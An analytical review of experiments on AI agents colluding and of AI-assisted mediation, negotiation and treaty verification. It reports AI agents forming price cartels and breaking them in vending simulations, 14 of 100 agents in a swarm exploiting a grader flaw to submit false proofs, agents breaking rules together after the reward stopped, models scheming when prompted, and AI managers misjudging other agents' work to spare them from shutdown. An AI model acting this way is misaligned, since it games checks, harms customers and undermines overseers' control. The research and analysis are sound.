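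The researchers looked for collusion in both the agents' messages and their actions. Another language model rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. For actions, the researchers calculated the gap between each agent's result and the best result it could have had, given what the others did. The pair had an advantage if its members had smaller gaps than their teammates.

With a private channel, the ratings rose by a statistically significant 0.51 points on average. The pair's advantage didn't reliably change. It rose in 11 of the 19 models, compared with the nine or ten expected by chance. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its joint reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19.

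The talk may also have been more innocent than the ratings suggest. In a message that Nakamura and colleagues present as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. That would be good behaviour in a public channel. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

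They did find a significant advantage for one model, GPT-4.1-mini, after running it 50 times instead of 10. But they had picked it because its effect was already large, so this result is only a reason to look further.

The audit also found agents that were willing to collude but not very good at it. They agreed on a plot in their messages but then often chose actions that didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Pairs running on Kimi K2 missed better options even when they could act first. Pairs gained less when explicitly told to deceive and manipulate teammates than when simply told to maximise their joint reward. In the hospital simulation, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than pairs made up only of hospital departments, which had fewer useful actions to choose from.

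### Fixing prices

Price-fixing is a good test of whether AIs can reach and keep an agreement, but a poor test of whether they would act against their owners, because a price cartel harms customers instead.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) summarises the earlier experiments. Simple pricing programs that learn by trial and error can keep prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Language models do this too, and harmless-looking phrases in their instructions change how much they do it. In simulated markets with several products, they have divided the products among themselves without being told to. Adding sellers makes collusion less common, although not at a steady rate.

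High prices alone don't prove that sellers are colluding, because a seller that has never considered undercutting its rival looks much the same as one that has tacitly agreed not to. When Cahyono tried out a market with two sellers, even agents with no shared history did not reliably compete, so there was no way to tell lasting collusion from inertia.

Messages between sellers are clearer evidence. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, aiming to finish with as much money as possible. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email each other.

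In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a price cartel in the Arena. According to Inc., Opus 4.6 was competing against Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the older Claude Opus 4.5, and told one of them that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2. Accounts differ on how many rivals joined and which products were covered. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal with one rival over the price of bottled water, while Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three rivals joined, with water priced at $3.00 and standard items at $2.50.

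Newer models have not been steadily less willing to collude. In May 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but did so less than earlier models and made less money than they did. The next month, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

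These deals can be fragile. In a July contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 after the others agreed (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece 2026).

Each seller has a short-term incentive to undercut the others. Suppose every customer buys from the cheapest machine, and the three machines split customers equally when their prices are the same. If all three charge $2.15, each seller earns 65 cents on each sale but gets only a third of the customers, which averages about 22 cents per customer in the market. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 averages 64 cents, almost three times as much, because it gets every customer until the others respond.

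Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. TechFeed gives their final balances as about $7,000 for Opus 5, $7,400 for Sol and $3,200 for Kimi. Kimi broke the fewest agreements and finished last, but this was a single contest, and Kimi may just have been worse at running a shop.

These agents were willing to collude and quickly agreed on terms, but they couldn't enforce them. Knowing that the others were AIs didn't help. They couldn't read each other's code and had no court to punish cheating, so they faced the same commitment problem as people. The contest is therefore evidence against assuming that AIs will trust each other just because they are AIs, though we can learn little from it about what they could do with the methods for making firm commitments described earlier.

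### Rule-breaking that outlasts the reward

Cahyono's main experiment found much more durable behaviour when the partners had little reason to betray each other. It used a game that Shi and colleagues designed in 2026. Two agents each check a piece of code for bugs, then decide whether to accept or reject the other's work. Under the rule, an agent may accept only if it has received the other's complete log. But the logs run to at least 2,000 characters and the agents can exchange only two rounds of 200-character messages, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. The agents earn points when their verdicts match whether the work was done correctly, so accepting usually earns points.

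In the earlier study by Shi and colleagues, pairs ended up accepting each other's work anyway in 94% of runs across ten models. To find out what would stop them, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs for each of three models, all of which had broken the rule together twice, and restarted each history with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents went on to break the rule.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
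|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| A notice says that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, with no explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Each violation costs 10 points, and an audit message names it | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only wiping both memories worked in every case. This supports Drexler's advice to use AIs that don't remember earlier tasks. There was less support for his advice to mix different models. Cahyono replaced one agent with a newcomer and kept the reward in place. Within five episodes, the pair was breaking the rule together again in 43 of 60 runs when the newcomer was the same model, and in 69 of 90 when it was a different one. The newcomer always followed the rule at first, then learned from the reward to break it. Mixing models offers little protection when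 the same incentive pushes them all in the same direction. Without the reward, the newcomer never broke the rule, but its partner often continued to do so alone.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this. An agent's points depend on its own verdict, so accepting usually earns it more points whatever the other agent does, and neither has to trust the other. Agents also could not follow the rule without rejecting good work. When Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faults in one agent's work, agents that had already broken the rule together read the full logs and accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. They had adopted a shortcut and were not protecting each other. The experiment is good evidence that a shared bad habit can survive a change in incentives, but weak evidence that agents will cover up a partner's bad work.

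### A hundred agents and 71 problems

A larger case came from a Google DeepMind experiment meant to study how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics, not whether they would cheat. DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes what happened. Clark (2026) gives a detailed account in *Import AI 472*, as does The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*.

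The researchers ran 100 Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, each with the persona of a mathematician. The agents had to prove 71 statements, some fairly simple and others open problems, in a formal language that a computer can check. They could post on a public board, send each other direct messages, and read a shared library to which the system automatically added every proof the grader accepted. The researchers told the agents not to cheat and warned that the organisers would detect any attempt and give no credit for it, but only the automatic grader enforced the ban.

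The run began at 11:18. By 12:15 the agents had correctly solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that allowed false proofs to pass. Over the next 27 minutes, the agents used the flaw to get all 34 remaining problems marked as solved.

The method spread mostly through the library. Agents looking there for useful techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they passed, and adopted the method. Later, agents also shared it in messages. The researchers sorted the agents into four groups.

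| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Used the flaw despite the instructions |
| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and protested |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed |

The converts changed their minds for two reasons. They had watched other agents submit false proofs without any consequence, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". They were also losing. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a problem claimed it permanently, so an honest agent could spend a long time on a hard proof and then lose the problem to a cheat who submitted a trivial proof.

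The whistleblowers acted without being told to. One went through the library, worked out what had happened, and wrote to three other agents that "we have been swindled". It filed bug reports demanding that the organisers disqualify the cheats, and wrote in its journal that it would prove nothing more until they restored fair conditions. Another tested the flaw, confirmed that it could be exploited, and chose not to exploit it. It posted a warning on the public board, reported the problem and left the simulation. A third guessed that the exercise was a test of whether agents would cheat, and demanded that the organisers cancel the false credit and reopen the problems. Several agents, including some that had cheated, proposed technical fixes.

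None of this stopped the cheating. Two dozen agents sent complaints to a feedback address, but the researchers found them only after the run. The agents also had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it. Drexler's argument that a single informer can ruin a plot assumes that someone is listening to the informer, and nobody was during this run.

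The evidence on agents' willingness to collude is mixed but not discouraging. Of the 38 agents that noticed the flaw being used, 24 protested and 14 cheated. All of them ran on the same model, so copies of one model acted differently when their circumstances differed. The Next Web notes that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the proportions might differ with another model or another prize.

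The experiment is less informative about agents' ability to reach agreements, because the agents that cheated hardly needed any. They were competing for credit, and each could use the flaw alone. The technique spread from agent to agent without a joint plan. This kind of copying can be harder to stop than a cartel, because there is no deal for anyone to betray.

The agents used the same channels to spread the cheat and to protest against it. The DeepMind researchers therefore recommend giving agents open channels that people and other agents can audit, a way to settle disputes, and penalties that increase with repeated offences. Without the library, the first agent would still have found the flaw, but the cheat would probably have spread more slowly, because most of the other agents learned of it there. The Next Web is therefore only partly right to conclude that cutting off communication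 would not have prevented the cheating and would only have removed the audit. A library that added new proofs only after a second check might have kept most of the benefit of both the audit and the slower spread.

Outside experiments, agents have also found ways to share information. Clark reports that in June 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI agents used a public wiki to pool answers to a research task. OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident.

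### What the agents were trying to do

In nearly all of these cases, the agents were pursuing a goal that someone had given them. The vending agents tried to make money because Andon Labs told them to, the mathematician agents tried to solve problems, and the agents on the wiki shared answers to complete their task. They ignored rules and other people's interests along the way, which is already dangerous. But Yudkowsky fears AIs that would ally because people stood in the way of their own long-term goals. An agent that cheats to finish its task may have no reason to ally with others once the task is done.

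An agent's motive can also come mostly from its prompt. In *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, Krakovna, Lindner and Ho (2026) gave Gemini models opportunities to misbehave while the models worked on Google's own alignment research code. The models didn't scheme unprompted, but they sometimes did when their instructions encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. The tests covered scheming in general rather than agreements between AIs, but they suggest that researchers who give agents a strong motive may be measuring the agents' obedience as much as their inclination to misbehave.

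A test of seven models by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz may be an exception. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports it as evidence that AI managers may misjudge other agents' work to save them from being shut down. If this holds in ordinary use, it would be closer to the solidarity among AIs that pessimists expect, because sparing other agents was not part of the managers' job.

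Most of the experiments were also short, and the researchers supplied much of what agents would need to collude. Zeng and Rudzicz provided the channel and a list of possible partners. In the Colosseum audit, each agent talked for a few rounds and then made its choices, with no later chance to reward or punish anyone. The vending simulation runs for much longer, with thousands of messages, but the only stake is a simulated bank balance. None of these studies attempted the much harder test of an alliance that has to stay secret for months, survive changes of membership and divide something valuable.

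Agents may behave differently when they think they are in a test. Zeng and Rudzicz found that Claude Sonnet 5 had always accepted the neutral private channel, but it always refused when the offer mentioned an outside evaluator, even one that couldn't see its decision. Laboratory tests may therefore overstate how often a model would refuse elsewhere. They could also understate it, because a model that thinks it is only playing a game may accept an unfair tool it would turn down if real people stood to lose.

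Current AI agents are not especially good at working with equals. Anthropic finds that they cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear result, but have trouble when they must work together as long-lived peers with their own goals. AIs with different goals would need this second skill to form an alliance. Companies want agents to have it for ordinary work, so it will probably improve.

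Tests of one agent at a time may miss some of the risk. Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that three of the most prominent recent AI safety incidents involved several agents, and that agents that are safe individually often don't form a safe group. In the DeepMind experiment, for example, most agents never cheated and many objected, but only 14 agents claimed every remaining problem.

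## Using AI to find agreements between people

The vending agents agreed on prices within a few messages and then cheated each other. People often have courts that would enforce a contract, but they fail to find terms that suit both sides, or they settle for worse terms than they could have had.

### Where better deals come from

Suppose two states are negotiating over fishing rights and the route of a railway. State A values the fishing rights at 80 points out of 100 and the railway at 20. State B values the fishing rights at 30 and the railway at 70. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 50 points. If A takes the fishing rights and B chooses the route, A gets 80 and B gets 70.

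Negotiators often miss gains like this. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which about one agreement in five left out something that both parties wanted. One cause is secrecy. A plays down its interest in the fishing rights because B, if it knew how badly A wanted them, could demand both the railway and a large payment. Another cause is that most negotiations have too many possible packages for people to examine. Ten issues with four options each allow 4^10 packages, just over a million.

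A computer can score a million possible deals in moments once it knows what each side wants. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, suggests that AI could simulate thousands of hours of negotiation before making a proposal. Finding out what people want is harder, but there is some evidence that AI can do it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that talks to people before a mediation begins. In the scenario its developers tested, the system's error in estimating people's preferences was 36% smaller than human mediators'.

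Forethought sketches three tools for finding agreements. In the first, which is for groups, an AI interviews 3 to 300 people privately, maps where they agree and disagree, and proposes next steps, which it revises as people approve or complain. Forethought thinks this is already fairly feasible, although participants could try to get their way by lying or by hiding instructions to the AI in their answers.

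The second is automated negotiation, in which each party has an AI delegate that learns what its client wants and asks questions only when it is unsure. The delegates talk through a neutral AI mediator, which learns each side's secrets but doesn't reveal them to the other. Each delegate then returns with a proposal and explains why it would be hard to get a better deal. Forethought admits that the security needed for high-stakes negotiations doesn't exist yet, and that making a delegate serve its client's real interests instead of pleasing the client is an unsolved problem. For example, a flattering delegate might tell a minister that her demands are reasonable when they are likely to make the talks collapse.

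The third tool is matchmaking, which would help people find others they could make a deal with. AI assistants would build a private profile of each user's wishes and search a shared registry, revealing just enough for two users to decide whether to talk. Forethought doesn't know how to keep the profiles private enough to prevent surveillance by companies and states without also letting criminals find partners unnoticed.

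### Lying to the mediator

Even a mediator that keeps secrets perfectly has to rely on what people tell it. Forethought concedes that, according to known impossibility theorems, people will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator unless it gives up many good deals.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a machine, and the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be 20, 50 or 90. Each reports a figure to the mediator. If the buyer's figure is higher, the mediator sets the price halfway between the two. Otherwise there is no deal. The table shows what the buyer gains if the seller is honest.

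| Seller's minimum | Buyer reports 100 (the truth) | Buyer reports 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 25 | 45 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 (no deal) |
| **Average** | 23.3 | 35 |

The buyer gains on average by lying, even though a third of the time the lie prevents a deal that both sides wanted. Better secrecy wouldn't remove the incentive to lie, because the seller never sees the buyer's report. The mediator could remove it by offering a fixed price of 75 whatever anyone reports, but then the seller who needs 90 would never sell. Forethought hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, or in which people find it hard to tell when lying would help.

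A smarter mediator therefore doesn't solve the problem of private information by itself. In the earlier territorial dispute, the stronger state could tell a mediator about its secret weapon in confidence, but a state without one could make the same claim. The mediator would have to inspect the weapon to know whether the claim was true.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the best-known AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, at Google DeepMind and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions.

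1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a simulated election picks the best ones.
4. The people rank these statements themselves and write private criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine uses the criticisms to write revised statements, and the people vote again.

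The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and paid them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the amateur mediator's 56% of the time, a modest lead. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

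The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side of the question, so a group split four to one scores 60. After using the machine, groups scored about eight points higher on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups also converged when they had preferred the human mediator's statement, so the method of private submissions and a joint statement may matter more than the AI.

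The machine's statements reflected the minority view as well as the majority's. On average, 29% of a group held the minority view. The first statements gave that view a weight of 29%, and the revised ones gave it 36%, because the minority had criticized the first ones.

Participants could try to gain influence by exaggerating how much they like or hate a draft. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) cite this as one reason to use rankings, which give someone who loathes a draft no more power than someone who mildly dislikes it. Rankings don't remove every reason to be dishonest, since participants can still rank tactically.

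Some critics doubt that a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with real deliberation, and that Habermas himself didn't want discussion steered towards consensus. This objection matters less for a treaty, where the parties have met to reach an agreement.

For treaties, a bigger limitation is that nobody in these experiments had to give anything up. Endorsing a paragraph about immigration is much easier than accepting fewer missiles. Even so, views on Brexit didn't change in a virtual citizens' assembly that the researchers ran with 200 people representative of the UK population.

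### Mediators in sales and disputes

Later experiments gave people something to bargain over. Yang and Nyarko used an idea from the 1980s called *post-settlement settlement*, in which the parties make a deal and a third party then tries to improve it. Pairs of people recruited online negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, an AI then interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted.

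This order gives people less reason to hide information. Before the price is set, a buyer who needs the domain for a product launch will hide her deadline, because the seller could charge more if he knew. Once she has a price that he can't change without her consent, she can safely reveal the deadline. He can then admit that he also wants to finish quickly.

Both sides accepted the AI's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. The proposals did not change the price in 73 pairs and mostly added terms about when and how to pay and who would handle the transfer. People in the AI groups rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for people who kept their original deal.

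Earlier software for the same purpose did much worse. In a test on the negotiation platform Inspire, 163 pairs had reached a deal that could be improved. Only 52 of them entered the second stage, where they had to reopen the negotiation themselves, and 21 ended up with a better deal. By contrast, Yang and Nyarko's participants only had to answer questions and accept or refuse.

It isn't clear how much the new terms were worth. Many were terms that a careful lawyer would add to any sale. The comparison group wasn't interviewed, so the participants who were may have been more satisfied partly because they had been asked what they wanted. The researchers had also told participants that they weren't competing with each other for the bonus, whereas rival companies or states usually are competing. And the method can only improve an existing deal, so it wouldn't help two states that can't reach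 one.

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested whether AI could help angry people reach a first deal. In each of 164 disputes, a person played an online seller and an AI played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had already posted a bad review of the other. The table shows how the disputes went with each kind of mediator.

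| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Chances to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Person without mediation experience | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | — |

The differences in how often talks failed are small enough to be due to chance. The AI did calm sellers, whose messages contained less anger, fear and sadness just after it spoke than just before. Their messages didn't show this drop after human mediators spoke. Sellers also got more of what they wanted with an AI mediator than with a human one when the two sides had different priorities, and so had more to trade. But the researchers told every mediator both sides' priorities in advance, whereas a real mediator would have to learn them from people with reasons to hide them.

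AI has had less success with group discussions. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people in groups of three discuss how to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 of real money at stake. AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but people preferred having one. They most often said that it made the discussion more inclusive, although participation was no more equal than without it. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes the same pattern in a 2025 study by Alsobay and colleagues. People's approval is therefore poor evidence that a facilitator is working. Parisi and colleagues used small, fast models and limited each discussion to five minutes, so their results don't rule out more success with larger models or longer discussions.

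### Whether the mediator would persuade instead

The facilitators in the charity experiment shifted the share that groups gave to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points, which would be $55 million of a billion-dollar aid budget. People reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where these shifts occurred.

A mediator could therefore produce agreement by persuading one side, without finding anything that suits both. AI is persuasive enough to make this a concern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AIs and people try to change British participants' views on political issues in typed conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to do research and could win up to £1,000.

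The debaters moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The AIs' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

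The researchers had told these AIs to persuade, so the results show what a mediator could do but not how it would normally behave. The Habermas Machine apparently didn't persuade people in this way, since Tessler and colleagues found no sign that groups moved towards whichever side its statements favoured. But its participants only read short statements that their whole group could see. A mediator that talks privately and at length with each side is much more like the AIs in Hackenburg's study, and neither side knows what it is telling the other.

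Letting each side refuse the proposal, as Yang and Nyarko did, protects people only if they can still recognise a bad deal after talking to the mediator. Hackenburg's result suggests that short messages would help. Each side could also have its own adviser, who doesn't speak to the mediator, examine the proposal. These precautions matter most if the mediator is unfaithful. An AI with its own goals could steer two governments towards the terms it preferred without colluding with any other AI.

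### Agents that negotiate for people

If each side has its own AI delegate, no single mediator has so much influence. Consumers can already buy something similar. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) notes that the major AI companies all offer agents that act for a user without asking for approval at each step, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode.

People may not give AI delegates enough freedom to be useful. Zhu and colleagues had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An advisor recommended a move, a coach commented on the move a player was planning, and a delegate made the move itself without asking. Players could ignore the AI and choose their own moves.

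In an earlier study of the same game, groups without AI achieved about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with access to the delegate achieved about eight percentage points more. This result is only suggestive, because it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The advisor and the coach made no measurable difference. Players often changed or ignored their suggestions and went back to the cautious, even swaps that people tend to make. Yet 44% of players said they would choose the advisor if they played again, and only 19% said they would choose the delegate.

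The design may have exaggerated the gap. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model used more than ten of those seconds, which left people less time to consider its advice. Governments would have weeks, but they would also care much more than a chip trader about making the final decision. They may therefore benefit little if the gains come mainly from letting the AI act alone.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded real goods on people's behalf. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee's agent then traded on an office messaging system without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The interviews took less than ten minutes, so the agents sometimes had little information about what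 people wanted, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which some people's agents ran on a weaker model, without telling them. For the same item, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. People with the weaker model didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated their deals as just as fair, and of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

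A government that didn't know its delegate was weaker could confidently sign a bad treaty. A government that suspected it might refuse to use delegates, and then neither side would benefit. Both sides could use the same model, but then they would share any flaw or hidden goal it had. The employees in the experiment were colleagues trading small items, so it is weak evidence of how delegates would cope with an opponent trying to trick them.

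Delegates could also help very large groups reach agreement. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can handle thousands of opinions, but people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. This saves people time, but they may never see the arguments that might have changed their minds. The groups that used the Habermas Machine converged partly because their members' views had changed.

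### Cartels and coups

All these tools would also work for people whose agreement harms others. Suppose someone planning a coup needs ten officers and has to approach them one at a time. If each has a 10% chance of reporting the approach, there is only a 35% chance that nobody does. A matchmaking tool that introduced people only when both had expressed interest would remove most of that risk, unless loyal officers pretended to be interested. A confidential mediator could also tell rival firms which price they would all accept, without any of them writing an incriminating email.

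Forethought admits these dangers and regards the overall balance as an open question, but it still wants people to build some versions of the tools. It argues that the benefits are very large and include helping the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. It also expects that someone will build the tools anyway, probably with less care, and thinks that some versions, such as facilitation that everyone can observe, are hard to misuse.

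80,000 Hours adds that few people want to cause harm. In its view, most harmful decisions come from misunderstandings or from failing to find a better solution, and these tools would help correct both. It also recommends giving many people access to them, so that no single group gets far ahead.

The point about intentions is weaker than it looks. A coup needs only a few people, and firms can fix prices just to increase profit, without wishing anyone harm. The argument that someone will build the tools anyway supports influencing how they work, but it doesn't show that building them sooner is good.

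Forethought's preference for open tools is easier to defend. A large, scattered public mainly needs help combining thousands of views, which it can do in the open. Plotters are few and mainly need secrecy, so open facilitation helps the public much more than it helps them. But rival states need secrecy too, because they won't reveal their negotiating limits to each other, so the tools that would help most with a treaty are also among the most useful for a cartel. Forethought expects businesses to adopt these tools before diplomats do, so price-fixers could get them first.

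## Using AI to verify and enforce agreements between people

Two sides that have found terms they both like may still fail to sign because of the commitment problem. Suppose states A and B dispute a region worth $10 trillion. A would win a war with probability 0.9, and fighting would cost each side $1 trillion. War is then worth $8 trillion to A (0.9 × 10 − 1) and nothing to B (0.1 × 10 − 1). Any peaceful split that gives A between $8 trillion and $10 trillion is better for both, because they share the $2 trillion that a war would destroy.

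Suppose A and B agree that A gets 9 and B gets 1, and B withdraws its troops. A could then seize B's share and a neighbouring province worth another 1, leaving B at −1. If B thinks A will keep its word with probability *t*, B's expected payoff from signing is *t* − (1 − *t*), or 2*t* − 1. Fighting is worth 0 to B, so B signs only if *t* is above 50%.

A can make up for some distrust by asking for less. If *t* is 40%, B will want at least 1.5, so A can get 8.5 at most. If *t* is 90%, B will settle for about 0.1, which leaves A about 9.9. If *t* is below one third, B will want more than 2, and A would rather fight than give up that much. Even a selfish A would therefore benefit from a way to prove that it will stop at the agreed line.

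### What AI might add

B would be more confident if it could read A's military plans, but A won't show them to enemy inspectors, who would remember what they saw. An AI inspector could read the plans, answer only the agreed question, such as whether A was preparing to cross the line, and keep no memory of the rest. In the earlier dispute over territory, the stronger state could use such an inspector to prove that it had a secret weapon without revealing how to counter it.

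Any inspector will make mistakes. Suppose it detects 95% of violations but also raises an alarm in 5% of cases where nothing is wrong. If B starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, an alarm raises this to only 68%. About a third of alarms would be false, so a state that treated every alarm as a betrayal would often punish an honest partner.

Cheap arbitration would help here. An AI arbitrator could examine each alarm within hours and rule on disputes too small to justify a human tribunal. The parties could also test it before signing by asking how it would rule in thousands of imaginary cases. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of very advanced AI, recommended something similar for AIs in the police and military. He wants rival factions to use AI to explore how such systems would act in a constitutional crisis, and to jointly approve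 the systems' principles.

A ruling also has to be enforced. In the example, A gains 2 by cheating. If A had deposited 2.2 that it would lose if caught, an inspector that caught 95% of violations would deter it. But someone would have to hold the deposit where A couldn't seize it, and few institutions could keep $2.2 trillion safe from a great power.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman consider a much stronger enforcer, an institution run by AIs. They argue that it could pursue an agreed set of goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Unlike human officials, who retire and reinterpret their instructions, digital systems can preserve exact copies of theirs. Such an institution would solve the commitment problem, because A could no longer break the deal. But nobody could correct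 a mistake in the goals either, unless the founders had provided a way to do so.

### What inspectors can check now

The most detailed recent plans for verification concern agreements to limit AI itself, and they rely mainly on counting chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are fairly hard to hide. Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than 16 high-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. Inspectors would at first need constant physical access to the monitored chips, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later replace some visits. Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it then, but they accept that inspections could leak secrets.

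The scenario *AI 2027* includes a list of ways in which the United States and China could check each other's compliance.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Agents, hackers and satellites look for large training runs | A country can hide a run on a well-guarded server |
| Switching chips off | Inspectors confirm that declared chips are not running | Both countries lose most of the benefits of AI |
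| Devices on chips | Hardware reports what each chip is computing | The owner may tamper with it |
| AI lie detection | Officials answer questions about compliance | Current detectors work badly, and politicians would resist better ones |

States could use the first two methods now. Undeclared chips are a problem for all the methods. According to *AI 2027*, a hidden site with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research at roughly 5% of the former speed. That might be tolerable for a short time, but over the years the side better at smuggling would pull ahead.

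A less drastic kind of agreement would let companies keep their chips running but limit how much computing power they spend on making AI more capable. Supporters call this *pacing*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job its chips run, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it took, and publish totals for each kind of work. In the paper's example, a company without limits spends 66% of its computing power on making its AI more capable. With limits, it spends 20% on this and 51% on serving customers.

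Dean and Larsen think companies could cheat the basic version of this scheme too easily. They estimate that extra auditing could keep the error at about 6%, even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If a company hid 6% of all its computing power and spent it on forbidden research, the total would be 26% instead of 20%, still far below 66%, so imperfect accounts can still slow a race considerably.

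The auditors would still have to decide which jobs count as capabilities activities. For example, making a model better at finding its own mistakes could be safety research or a way to build a stronger model. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that reasonable experts should mostly agree on, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. The simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does, but this would leave no room for extra safety research. An AI arbitrator could help by applying a complicated definition to millions of log entries, which no human panel could do.

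Confidential inspection has been tried in practice, with people making the final judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes how METR, an independent evaluator, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers.

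This is close to what a treaty would need, since outsiders learned the answer without learning the secrets. But they had to trust METR, and a rival government would probably want its own inspector or a say in choosing one. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and an inspector that could answer only "yes" or "no" would have hidden that uncertainty.

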